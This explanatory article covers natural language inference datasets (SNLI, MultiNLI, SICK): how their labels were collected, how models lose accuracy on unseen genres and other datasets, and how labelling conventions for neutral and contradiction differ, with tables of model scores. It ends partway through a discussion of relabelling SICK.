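# Natural language inference under shift: new genres, other datasets, HANS and Adversarial NLI

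## What is natural language inference, and how are its test sets built?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a short text, the hypothesis, follows from another text that is taken as true, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For example, if the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so that pair is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might describe the same scene, but there is no stick in the premise and the dogs' age isn't given, so the pair is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because it cannot be true of dogs that are running. All four sentences come from the instructions to writers in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), which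 introduced the Stanford dataset SNLI.

The task appeals to researchers because a model only has to pick one of three labels, yet the right label can depend on almost any feature of the language, including word meanings, quantifiers, tense and what a pronoun refers to. Scoring is also simple, since accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model's label matches the dataset's. For years, researchers usually trained a model on one large NLI dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Models that did well on those pairs often did much worse on pairs from other sources, and researchers have argued since about whether unfamiliar text or learned shortcuts are to blame. That argument is hard to follow without knowing how people made the pairs. The task is still in use, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) describes it as a way to evaluate large language models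 and detect their hallucinations, or made-up statements.

### What counts as following from a text

In NLI, "follows from" has a looser meaning than in logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish several relations that NLI datasets tend to treat as one. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", and the inference would hold for any other adjectives. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" merely suggests that some students did not, yet an NLI dataset may well count that as entailment. In practice the labels record what typical annotators think follows, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou call "entailment by democracy". They worry that people make systematic reasoning errors, so a model could score well by copying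 those errors.

The definition of entailment was deliberately loose from the start. In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran the first shared challenge on the task, then called recognising textual entailment (RTE), and described it in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*. They wanted one common test for the inferences that practical systems need, such as whether a passage supports a candidate answer to a question. So they defined entailment by what people would typically infer, using ordinary background knowledge, and told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. For example, one text reports a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The pair counts as an entailment even though he could have been badly wounded in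 the shootout and died in 1994.

That first challenge had two labels, true and false. The fourth, in 2008, split "false" into contradiction and unknown, and later large datasets made three labels standard. Some later test sets, including HANS, went back to two labels, so researchers have to merge neutral and contradiction before scoring a three-label model on them.

### SNLI: three sentences for every caption

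By 2015 the RTE sets, each with fewer than a thousand examples, were far too small to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues also faced a subtler problem, which was that the correct label can depend on whether two sentences describe the same event. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are neutral if they describe different ones. Neither assumption works as a general rule. If sentences are never assumed to share an event, hardly any two contradict each other unless they make sweeping universal claims. If they always are, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch.

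They solved this by tying both sentences to a single scene. The premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read one caption without seeing the photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. Because workers couldn't see the photo, the labels had to depend on the text alone. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs: 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (choosing settings while building a model) and 10,000 for testing. Since every caption yields one hypothesis per label, the labels are almost equally common, and random guessing gets about a third of the pairs right.

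In this collection protocol, workers start with a label, such as "definitely false", and write a sentence to fit it. Any habit a worker develops while writing false sentences therefore enters the data along with that label. Bowman and colleagues saw a crude form of this during collection, when a few workers reused the same sentence for many different captions, and added a warning to the instructions.

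They then checked about a tenth of the pairs, including every development and test pair. Four more workers, from a pool of about 30 trusted ones, labeled each of these pairs, so each had five labels, including its author's original one. The gold label, which researchers use to score models, is the one that at least three of the five people chose. For 2.0% of these pairs, no label got three votes. They have a dash instead of a gold label in the released files, and researchers normally leave them out.

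All five labels agreed on 58.3% of the checked pairs, and an individual label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. The second figure compares each annotator with a majority that the annotator's own vote helped to form. A model could in principle match the majority more often than any single annotator does, so 89.0% is not a ceiling for models. Neutral caused the most disagreement. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. For a caption about a smiling costumed woman holding an umbrella, one worker wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." One label was entailment, one was contradiction and three were neutral, so the gold label is neutral by a bare majority.

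Most training pairs never went through this check and have only their author's label. Among the checked pairs, the majority chose a different label from the author's in 6.8% of cases, and another 2.0% had no majority. If the unchecked pairs are similar, roughly one in eleven training labels would lack majority support.

### MultiNLI: the same instructions, ten kinds of text

The photo captions in SNLI describe visible scenes in short, plain sentences and seldom mention beliefs, past events or what ought to happen. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, which keeps the SNLI protocol almost unchanged but replaces the captions with sentences from ten genres of American English.

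Only five of the genres have training data:

- fiction
- government documents
- articles from the magazine *Slate*
- telephone conversations
- travel guides

The other five appear only in the development and test sets:

- the report of the 9/11 Commission
- face-to-face conversations
- fundraising letters
- non-fiction books from Oxford University Press
- short pieces about language from the magazine *Verbatim*

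The training set has 392,702 pairs, about 77,000 to 83,000 from each of five genres. Each of the ten genres has 2,000 development pairs and 2,000 test pairs. The development and test pairs from the five training genres form the matched sets, and those from the other five form the mismatched sets. No premise appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

The workers again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, this time about "the situation or event in the line". Williams and colleagues used five versions of the prompt to suit different genres, including one for the emotionally difficult 9/11 material, and hired 387 workers through a different platform. Validation used the same rule of three votes in five. To keep the validators careful, they labelled one percent of the pairs themselves and paid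 a one-dollar bonus whenever a validator's answer matched theirs.

MultiNLI's language is much harder than SNLI's. Premises average 22.3 words, against 14.1 in SNLI. Negation appears in 31% of development pairs, against 5% in SNLI. Verbs of belief such as "know" and "think" appear in 19%, and modal verbs such as "should" in 28%; in SNLI both are under 1%. Some pairs need knowledge that neither sentence supplies. One premise from *Slate* is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The gold label is neutral, though one validator chose entailment, probably because lacto-vegetarians eat dairy.

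Williams and colleagues expected the sinking-boat problem to return in text that doesn't describe pictures, and were surprised that annotators agreed about as well as they had for SNLI. An individual label matches the gold label 88.7% of the time, against 89.0% in SNLI, and 1.8% of the checked pairs have no gold label. Agreement varies a little by genre, from 87.1% for *Slate* to 90.1% for the 9/11 report and the letters. Averaged over genres, it is slightly higher in the mismatched half (89.0%) than in the matched half (88.4%). So if a model does worse on the mismatched sets, noisier labels are unlikely to be the reason.

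In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, a report on a competition built on MultiNLI, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) describe the matched sets as an in-domain test and the mismatched sets as a cross-domain test. These labels fit the source text, but both halves share the same instructions, pool of workers and validation, so the mismatched sets test very little besides unfamiliar premises.

### SICK: sentences edited by rule

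SICK is older and much smaller, and it was built for a different purpose. Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, wanted to test whether models that represent word meanings as lists of numbers could combine them into the meaning of a sentence. This required sentences with plenty of negation, quantifiers and changes of word order, but without the names, idioms and clipped headline style that would complicate the test. They created the sentences by editing captions according to rules, instead of asking people to write hypotheses. For example, they added a negation or replaced a word with one of similar meaning. They then paired up the results, and crowdworkers gave each pair one of the three labels and rated on a five-point scale how closely the two sentences were related.

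The version of SICK that most researchers use has 9,927 pairs, 5,000 for training and 4,927 for testing, according to *Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2018). Because workers did not write the sentences on request, their ideas of what a "false sentence" sounds like cannot affect the text. But SICK's partly automatic, rule-based construction introduced spurious patterns of its own, which Bowman and colleagues complained about. The labels are also inconsistent. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A, but *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites an earlier study showing that SICK's annotators did not always label the two directions that way. This may well be another case of the boat problem, since nothing in SICK's design requires the two sentences to describe the same scene.

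### The models, and two ways to train them

The earlier NLI models learned the task from scratch. Their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, got their values almost entirely from training on labelled NLI pairs. The exception was that these models usually started from ready-made word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Three of these models come up repeatedly.

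- CBOW, short for continuous bag of words, adds up the embeddings of the words in each sentence and so ignores their order.
- A BiLSTM reads each sentence word by word in both directions, keeping a running memory, and averages the results into one representation per sentence.
- ESIM, from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* by Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), also reads with BiLSTMs but then matches each word of the premise with the most relevant words of the hypothesis, and the other way round, before it compares them.

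In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pretrained a network on billions of words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia, mostly by having it predict hidden words. They then fine-tuned it, training the whole network further on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, the network receives the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence with a separator between them. The only new part is a small output layer that turns the network's result into one of three labels.

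- BERT predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, and comes in a base size of 110 million parameters and a large size of 340 million.
- RoBERTa is BERT with a better training recipe, for which Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and dropped an exercise in judging whether two passages follow one another.
- T5, from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), treats every task as text in and text out, so it answers an NLI problem by writing out the label.

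A model's score depends on where the test pairs come from. Test data is in-distribution if people produced it in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Some out-of-distribution sets differ from the training data much more than others. MultiNLI's mismatched sets change the genre but keep the protocol. Testing an SNLI model on SICK keeps the captions but changes how the hypotheses were produced. Sets whose makers did not try to sample ordinary text differ even more. These include HANS, a challenge set built to expose shortcuts, and Adversarial NLI, whose writers kept trying until a chosen model got an example wrong. The table lists the three standard datasets that the others depart from.

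| Dataset | Source text | Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK (2014) | Caption sentences | Nobody from scratch: rules edited existing sentences | Entailment, neutral, contradiction; also relatedness from 1 to 5 | 9,927 pairs | Test how models combine word meanings |
| SNLI (2015) | Flickr30k photo captions | About 2,500 crowdworkers, three sentences per caption | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 570,152 pairs | Provide enough data to train neural networks |
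| MultiNLI (2017) | Ten genres of written and spoken American English | 387 crowdworkers, three sentences per premise | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 392,702 training pairs, plus 20,000 for development and 20,000 for testing | Cover more of the language, and test on unseen genres |

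## How much accuracy do models lose on genres absent from training?

Models lose almost no accuracy on the five MultiNLI genres that have no training data. When Williams and colleagues released the dataset, they trained three models on it and tested each on the matched set, which covers the training genres, and the mismatched set, which covers the other five. ESIM, the strongest, scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. The BiLSTM scored 66.9% on both, and CBOW scored 64.8% and 64.5%. Always choosing the most common label gets about 36%, so accuracy could have fallen much further on the new genres.

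### How large a gap could luck produce?

A different sample of 10,000 test pairs from the same genres would give a slightly different score. If a model labels a fraction p of n pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For ESIM, with p at 0.72 and n at 10,000, that is about 0.45 percentage points. The two sets contain different pairs, so their sampling errors are independent, and the standard error of the gap between the two scores is √2 times as large, or about 0.6 points.

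ESIM's gap of 0.2 points is a third of that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points on the unseen genres to a gain of 1.0, so the data are consistent with no gap, but also with a loss of one point.

If several models all scored slightly lower on the mismatched set, that wouldn't prove that the genres' absence from training caused the drop, because every model answers the same pairs. If the mismatched set happened to contain slightly harder pairs, all the models would do slightly worse on it.

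### Single genres differ much more

ESIM scores lowest on *Slate*, a genre in its training data, and almost seven points higher on fundraising letters, a genre absent from training. With 2,000 test pairs per genre, the standard error of a difference between two genres is about 1.4 points, so this difference is nearly five standard errors.

| Genre | In training? | Mean premise length (words) | Premises parsed as full sentences | Annotator agreement | ESIM | CBOW |
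|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Yes | 14.4 | 94% | 89.4% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Government | Yes | 24.4 | 90% | 87.4% | 74.8% | 67.5% |
| *Slate* | Yes | 21.4 | 94% | 87.1% | 67.9% | 60.6% |
| Telephone | Yes | 25.9 | 71% | 88.3% | 72.2% | 63.7% |
| Travel | Yes | 24.9 | 97% | 89.9% | 73.7% | 64.6% |
| 9/11 report | No | 20.6 | 98% | 90.1% | 71.9% | 63.2% |
| Face-to-face | No | 18.1 | 91% | 89.5% | 71.2% | 66.3% |
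| Letters | No | 20.0 | 95% | 90.1% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Oxford non-fiction | No | 25.7 | 96% | 88.1% | 71.7% | 62.8% |
| *Verbatim* | No | 28.3 | 93% | 87.3% | 71.9% | 62.7% |

It is hard to say what makes a genre difficult. Premise length, the broken-off sentences of transcribed speech, and annotator disagreement all predict ESIM's scores poorly, even though long premises give a model more to process and gold labels are less reliable where annotators disagree. Government documents have long premises and low agreement, yet ESIM does best on them. Telephone conversations have by far the most fragments, and ESIM's score there is average.

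Across the ten genres, the correlation between premise length and accuracy is about 0.03 for ESIM and about −0.5 for CBOW. The CBOW result makes sense because the model adds up the word vectors in a sentence, so each word counts for less in a longer one. Annotator agreement correlates at about 0.4 with ESIM's accuracy, but this falls to about 0.1 without *Slate*. With only ten genres, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

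Williams and colleagues attributed *Slate*'s difficulty to its wide range of topics and linguistic phenomena. They also trained a separate CBOW model on each training genre. The one trained on *Slate* did better than the others on the 9/11 report and *Verbatim*, so varied training text may help a model on other genres even if the text itself is hard.

The BiLSTM accuracies that Nangia and colleagues report by genre don't fit this pattern. *Slate* is the model's second-best genre, at 68.4%, and letters are its worst, at 66.4%. All ten scores lie within about two points of each other, which is no more variation than chance would produce. The result is odd because the BiLSTM's overall accuracy falls between those of CBOW and ESIM, and both of those models did worst on *Slate*.

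*Slate*, the hardest genre, also affects the comparison between the two halves. ESIM averages 73.4% on the other four training genres, about a point above its mismatched score. Dropping a genre after seeing the results is cherry-picking, but it shows how much the gap depends on which genres were put in each half. Treating the ten genres as a sample of all the kinds of English a model might be given roughly doubles the standard error of ESIM's gap, to about 1.3 points.

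### Better models, same gap

Williams and colleagues expected the gap to become more conspicuous as models fit the training genres more closely, and Nangia and colleagues thought it might. The first test was the RepEval 2017 competition, in which five teams entered seven systems. The rules required each system to turn each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before comparing the two, which ruled out word-by-word matching like ESIM's.

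Only one of the seven systems, the entry by Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal, did worse on the mismatched set, scoring 73.5% compared with 74.5% on the matched set. The organisers scored the final entries on three-quarters of the test pairs, so the standard error of a gap was about 0.7 points. Among seven systems, one gap of this size is not surprising.

The systems worked on unfamiliar genres even though their sentence representations clearly carried information about genre or topic. Nangia and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from the matched test set and, for each system, found the other sentence in the set with the most similar representation. This nearest sentence came from the same genre in 55% to 74% of cases, depending on the system, against about 20% by chance. Some of this is trivial, since the nearest sentence was often a hypothesis written for the same premise.

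Pretrained models then raised accuracy by about 18 points without opening a gap between genres seen in training and genres absent from it. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the MultiNLI development sets. They trained all three on SNLI and MultiNLI, and XLNet on some further NLI data. No model's gap exceeded 0.3 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.4 at RoBERTa's level of accuracy.

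Results from 2026 look the same. *MaBERT* (2026) compares encoders that mix Transformer and Mamba layers, after a short pretraining run. One of the best mixtures scores 80.4% on the matched set and 80.6% on the mismatched set, and scores vary by more than a point between runs. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, fine-tuned MiniLM, a 33-million-parameter model, on 30,000 MultiNLI pairs. Averaged over three seeds, it scored 1.2 points higher on the unseen genres. That is about two standard errors, so the mismatched development set may be slightly easier for this model. Their own system, which translates both sentences into logical formulas before comparing them, scored 62.0% on the mismatched set and 61.4% on the matched set.

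| System | Matched | Mismatched | Loss on unseen genres (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 72.3% | 72.1% | 0.2 | Williams and colleagues |
| Best RepEval entry (several models combined) | 74.9% | 74.9% | 0.0 | Nangia and colleagues |
| BERT | 86.7% | 86.4% | 0.3 | Nie and colleagues |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 89.4% | 0.2 | Nie and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 90.6% | 0.2 | Nie and colleagues |
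| Transformer–Mamba mixture | 80.4% | 80.6% | −0.2 | *MaBERT* |
| MiniLM, 30,000 training pairs | 79.1% | 80.3% | −1.2 | Feng and Bikakis |

Because matched and mismatched accuracy differ so little, many researchers stopped reporting them separately. *GLUE* (2018), which introduced a widely used collection of language tasks, averages its baseline models' matched and mismatched accuracies into one MultiNLI score. *LOFT* (2026), which presents a more efficient fine-tuning method, reports only matched accuracy, although its code can evaluate both sets.

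### Training on a single genre

The standard training set covers five genres, so training on only one is a harder test. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on telephone conversations alone. The model scored 81.4% on new telephone pairs, 80.8% on face-to-face conversations and 82.3% on letters. They concluded that accuracy "only slightly fluctuates".

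But the letters may simply be easier. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose a model trained on genre A scores 90 on A but only 75 on genres B and C, so it seems to lose 15 points on each. Suppose also that a model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C. The first model then scores only five points below the B-trained model on B, and five points above the C-trained model on C. Calderon and colleagues call the fall from a model's score on its own genre the source drop, and its shortfall against a model trained on the new genre the target drop. The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty between the two genres.

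Both drops come from experiments on the five MultiNLI genres that have training data. For each genre, models were trained on 50,000 pairs from that genre and tested on the other four. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.

- The base-size RoBERTa fell from 85.8 on its own genre to 83.1 on the others, on average.
- The large RoBERTa fell from 89.3 to 87.8.
- The large version of DeBERTa, a later pretrained model, fell from 90.4 to 88.9.

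Every genre serves as both the training genre and the new one, so differences in difficulty cancel out of these averages, and the average drop of about 1.5 to 2.6 points comes from the genre being unfamiliar. Individual source drops can be larger, up to 4.8 points for the large RoBERTa, but its largest target drop is 2.9. Across the fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty between two genres accounts for 83% of the variation in source drops, so much of the drop on a particular new genre comes from that genre being harder.

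ESIM scores 2.5 points higher on letters than on telephone conversations, even though it was trained only on the conversations. If letters are that much easier for BERT too, its gain of 0.9 points could hide a small loss from the change of genre.

### Why is the gap so small?

Models lose little accuracy on new genres partly because the usual training set is varied. Calderon and colleagues found a small loss after training on one genre, and this loss mostly disappears when models train on five. Their experiment also used fewer pairs, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

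Another part of the explanation is that workers wrote the hypotheses in short, complete sentences, whatever the premise looked like. In every genre, a parser recognised between 96% and 99% of hypotheses as full sentences, even for the telephone conversations, where it recognised only 71% of premises as full sentences. One rambling telephone premise, about somebody noticing something, includes the words "somewhat melodious in other words it wasn't just you know". Its hypothesis is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all." So on the mismatched sets, the hypothesis in each pair is still in a style familiar from training.

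The instructions overlap too. Annotators got the same prompt for the Oxford books and *Verbatim* as for *Slate*, government documents and travel guides, and the same prompt for face-to-face conversations as for telephone conversations. Only the letters and the 9/11 report had their own prompts, and annotators still had to write the same three kinds of sentence for them.

Using the same workers for training and test data did not consistently raise accuracy in tests on MultiNLI, although a model could learn individual writers' habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran these tests on MultiNLI's training and matched data in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* Giving BERT the writer's identity with each pair raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%, so writers do have habits that help to predict the label. But when they tested on pairs by writers excluded from training, accuracy ranged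 from 4.6 points below a random split of the same size to 4.6 points above.

They then moved up to 30% of a held-out writer's pairs into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining pairs barely changed, although the same step added 10 to 20 points on two question-answering datasets. It should have risen sharply if the writer's unfamiliar habits had been the problem. In MultiNLI, some writers just produce harder pairs than others. I think this makes the shared pool of writers a weak explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out the shared instructions, since the held-out writers followed them too.

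The genres may also be closer than their names suggest. Telephone and face-to-face conversations are both transcribed speech, *Slate* and *Verbatim* are both magazine writing for general readers, and nine of the ten genres come from a single collection of American English. But vocabulary gives this explanation little support. Calderon and colleagues compared word frequencies across domains in seven language tasks, and the five MultiNLI training genres differed more than the domains of any other task. Yet fine-tuned models lost only 2.7 points on average when they changed genre in NLI, compared with 23 points when the task was to find opinions about particular features in reviews. If the genres are close, they must be close in the kinds of inference they require, which word counts don't measure.

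### What the mismatched sets can test

A good mismatched score is evidence that a model doesn't need labelled examples from a genre to classify sentence pairs from it, which was not obvious in 2017. The result is weaker for pretrained models, because a genre missing from the NLI training data may still appear in the huge amounts of unlabelled text used for pretraining, which probably include plenty of magazine prose and non-fiction.

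A model's score on a mismatched genre doesn't show how much of its error comes from the genre's difficulty and how much from the genre's absence from training. Separating the two requires the target drop, the difference in accuracy between this model and one trained on that genre. The mismatched genres have no training data, so the target drop can't be measured.

Comparing accuracy on MultiNLI's matched and mismatched sets also barely detects reliance on shortcuts. If the instructions lead most workers to write false sentences in a similar way, the resulting annotation artefacts will appear in all ten genres, and a model that relies on them will do equally well on both sets. Outside MultiNLI, those artefacts may be absent. For example, a system that checks machine-written summaries against their sources has to judge sentences that nobody wrote to fit a label. Even moving between MultiNLI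 and SNLI, which share most of their protocol, lowers accuracy far more than changing genre within MultiNLI.

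## Why do models trained on one inference dataset do badly on another?

Models do badly on a second dataset partly because its sentences are unfamiliar, and partly because its annotators distinguished neutral from contradiction differently. The problem is worst on SICK. Models trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs from SNLI or MultiNLI get little more than half of SICK's pairs right, about what they would get by always answering "neutral".

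### Six models on three datasets

The fullest early evidence comes from *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018), in which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on both together, then tested each on data from the other sets. They considered SICK too small to train on, so they used all 9,840 pairs in their version as a test set. For MultiNLI, they tested on the matched development set because the test labels aren't public.

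Two of the six models, BiLSTM-max and HBMP, turn each sentence into a list of numbers before comparing the sentences. The other four are ESIM; KIM, which adds facts about word meanings from the lexical database WordNet; ESIM combined with ELMo, a pretrained language model older than BERT; and the base-size BERT.

| Training data | Test data | ESIM | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0% | 90.4% |
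| SNLI | MultiNLI | 59.2% | 75.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.8% | 84.0% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 66.4% | 80.4% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.9% | 55.0% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | SNLI | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | SICK | 54.5% | 59.1% |

On average, models were 24.9 points less accurate on an unfamiliar dataset than on the one they were trained on. But 18 of the 30 results in this average are on SICK, where the mean drop was 29.9 points. Models trained on SNLI lost 26.0 points on MultiNLI, while models trained on MultiNLI lost only 8.5 on SNLI.

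About 56% of SICK's pairs are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would beat most of the 18 SICK scores. Only BERT trained on both datasets does clearly better than that, by just about three points.

More sophisticated models didn't help much with SICK. KIM held up better than its rivals in an earlier test that changed single words in SNLI premises, but here its average drop of 25.5 points was slightly larger than the average for all six models. BERT had the smallest average drop, at 22.5 points, entirely because it transferred better between SNLI and MultiNLI; on SICK, its accuracy fell slightly more than the other models' did on average.

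### The size of the loss depends on the comparison

BERT trained on MultiNLI scores 80.4% on SNLI, 10 points below the 90.4% it scores after training on SNLI itself. The drop from its 84.0% accuracy on MultiNLI is only 3.6 points, but this understates the problem because SNLI is the easier dataset.

In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the source drop is 3.6 points and the target drop is 10.0. The 6.4-point gap between them is the difference between BERT's two in-domain scores.

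When BERT is trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, the drop in its score overstates the effect of changing the training set, because BERT scores lower on MultiNLI even when trained on it. BERT trained on SNLI scores 90.4% on SNLI and 75.5% on MultiNLI, a drop of 14.9 points. BERT trained on MultiNLI scores 84.0% on MultiNLI, only 8.5 points higher than the SNLI-trained model.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment doesn't settle whether MultiNLI or SNLI is the better training set for use elsewhere. They concluded that training on several genres helps, because the source drop is much smaller from MultiNLI to SNLI than from SNLI to MultiNLI. But for all six models, the target drop is larger from MultiNLI to SNLI, averaging 19.1 points against 15.3 in the other direction.

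An experiment by Williams and colleagues is better evidence that training on captions prepares models poorly for other text. They trained CBOW models on single MultiNLI genres and another on a random 15% of SNLI, which made the training sets similar in size. The SNLI model did worse on every MultiNLI genre than any of the models trained on MultiNLI genres. Each of those models had seen only one genre, so their advantage can't have come from training on a variety of genres.

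Williams and colleagues had also found a large target drop in the other direction. Their ESIM scored 60.7% on SNLI after training on MultiNLI and 86.7% after training on SNLI, a target drop of 26.0 points. The source drop was 11.6 points, from a matched MultiNLI score of 72.3%. In the later experiment, ESIM trained on MultiNLI scored almost six points higher on SNLI, so differences of a few points between papers may just reflect how each team set up the model.

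Mixing some SNLI pairs into the MultiNLI training data raised ESIM's SNLI accuracy to 79.7% and hardly changed its matched MultiNLI accuracy, which was 72.4%. BERT did as well on SNLI when trained on both full datasets as when trained on SNLI alone. One network can therefore learn both datasets, perhaps because they require much the same skill, but a model could also learn to recognise SNLI's captions and treat them differently.

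The same pattern appears in much larger models. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on only 128 pairs from SNLI or MultiNLI. Because datasets differ in their annotation policies, they removed the neutral pairs, which leaves two labels and makes chance accuracy 50%. Their largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 89.0% on MultiNLI and 96.1% on SNLI when trained and tested on the same dataset. When trained on the other dataset, it scored 86.0% on MultiNLI and 86.8% on SNLI. These figures are averages of three runs, and the last is especially rough, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

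| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Source drop (points) | Target drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | MultiNLI | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| ESIM | MultiNLI | SNLI | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| BERT-base | SNLI | MultiNLI | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| BERT-base | MultiNLI | SNLI | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| OPT 30B, no neutral pairs | SNLI | MultiNLI | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| OPT 30B, no neutral pairs | MultiNLI | SNLI | 2.2 | 9.3 |

The source drop helps estimate how far a model's published score might fall on new data. The target drop is more useful for deciding whether to collect training pairs of the new kind. But a large target drop doesn't prove that the transferred model is bad at inference, because a model trained on SNLI can exploit habits of SNLI's writers that a model trained on MultiNLI may never have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suspected that the two datasets contain different annotation artefacts, which would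 make transfer harder.

### SICK has familiar sentences and unfamiliar labels

BERT trained on SNLI scores 75.5% on MultiNLI but only 56.9% on SICK. SICK has the same kind of text as SNLI, while MultiNLI shares SNLI's collection protocol. These results suggest that unfamiliar text is not the main obstacle.

SICK isn't especially hard either. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base-size BERT on SICK's own 4,500 training pairs, and it scored 85.3% on the test set. That is about 28 points higher than BERT trained on SNLI and 30 points higher than BERT trained on MultiNLI, although those two models were tested on the whole dataset instead of just the test half. Feng and Bikakis got 87.1% from the much smaller MiniLM with 3,722 training pairs. So a model learns something about SICK from a few thousand SICK pairs that it doesn't learn from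 more than 900,000 pairs of the other two datasets.

A model trained on SICK partly learns where its annotators put the boundary between neutral and contradiction. In SNLI, both sentences are assumed to describe the same photo, so any clash between them makes a contradiction. For example, one premise describes a man with a tattoo on his arm, and the hypothesis is "A man with no tattoos is getting a massage." The gold label is contradiction, even though the sentences could easily be about two different men.

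SICK's annotators instead saw two sentences that were already written. They had a short example of each label but no rule about whether the sentences described the same scene, and they often allowed for the possibility that they didn't. In one pair, a young child is running over fallen leaves in the first sentence and lying on a leaf-covered gravel road in the second. The gold label is neutral, but BERT trained on SNLI predicted contradiction, which would be a sensible answer in SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction than SNLI, closer to logical contradiction.

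But SICK isn't consistent about this. *NeuralLog* (2021), which describes a system combining neural and logical reasoning, points out that SICK labels the pair about folding and unfolding a tortilla as neutral, and the pair about playing and not playing a guitar as a contradiction. Either label makes sense, depending on whether the two sentences are about the same man. The table shortens some of the sentences.

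| Dataset | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | A person is waterskiing in a river | A dog is waterskiing in a river | Contradiction |
| SICK | A cowboy is riding a horse | A cowgirl is riding a horse | Neutral |
| SICK | A blond child is going down a slide | A child with dark hair is going down a slide | Contradiction |
| SICK | A man is folding a tortilla | A man is unfolding a tortilla | Neutral |
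| SICK | A man is playing a guitar | A man is not playing a guitar | Contradiction |

Other mistakes are unrelated to labelling conventions. BERT trained on SNLI answered neutral when the premise was "There is no one typing" and the hypothesis was "Someone is typing on a keyboard". Sentences like these are common in SICK, but negation is rare in SNLI, so the model had few examples to learn from. BERT trained on MultiNLI answered neutral for a pair in which the only change was from "a tan dog" to "a dog with a tan coat". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis printed only a handful of randomly chosen errors, too few to tell how common each kind is.

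### How much do corrected labels explain?

Researchers have corrected SICK's labels more than once. *MonaLog* (2019), which presents a logic-based NLI system, reports that an early effort checked 3,016 pairs and changed 409 labels, about 14%.

Kalouli and colleagues later went through the whole dataset. They first ran five logic-based systems on every pair. They kept an original entailment or contradiction label if at least three systems agreed with it, and a neutral label only if all five did. That left 3,138 pairs, which they labelled by hand over two years.

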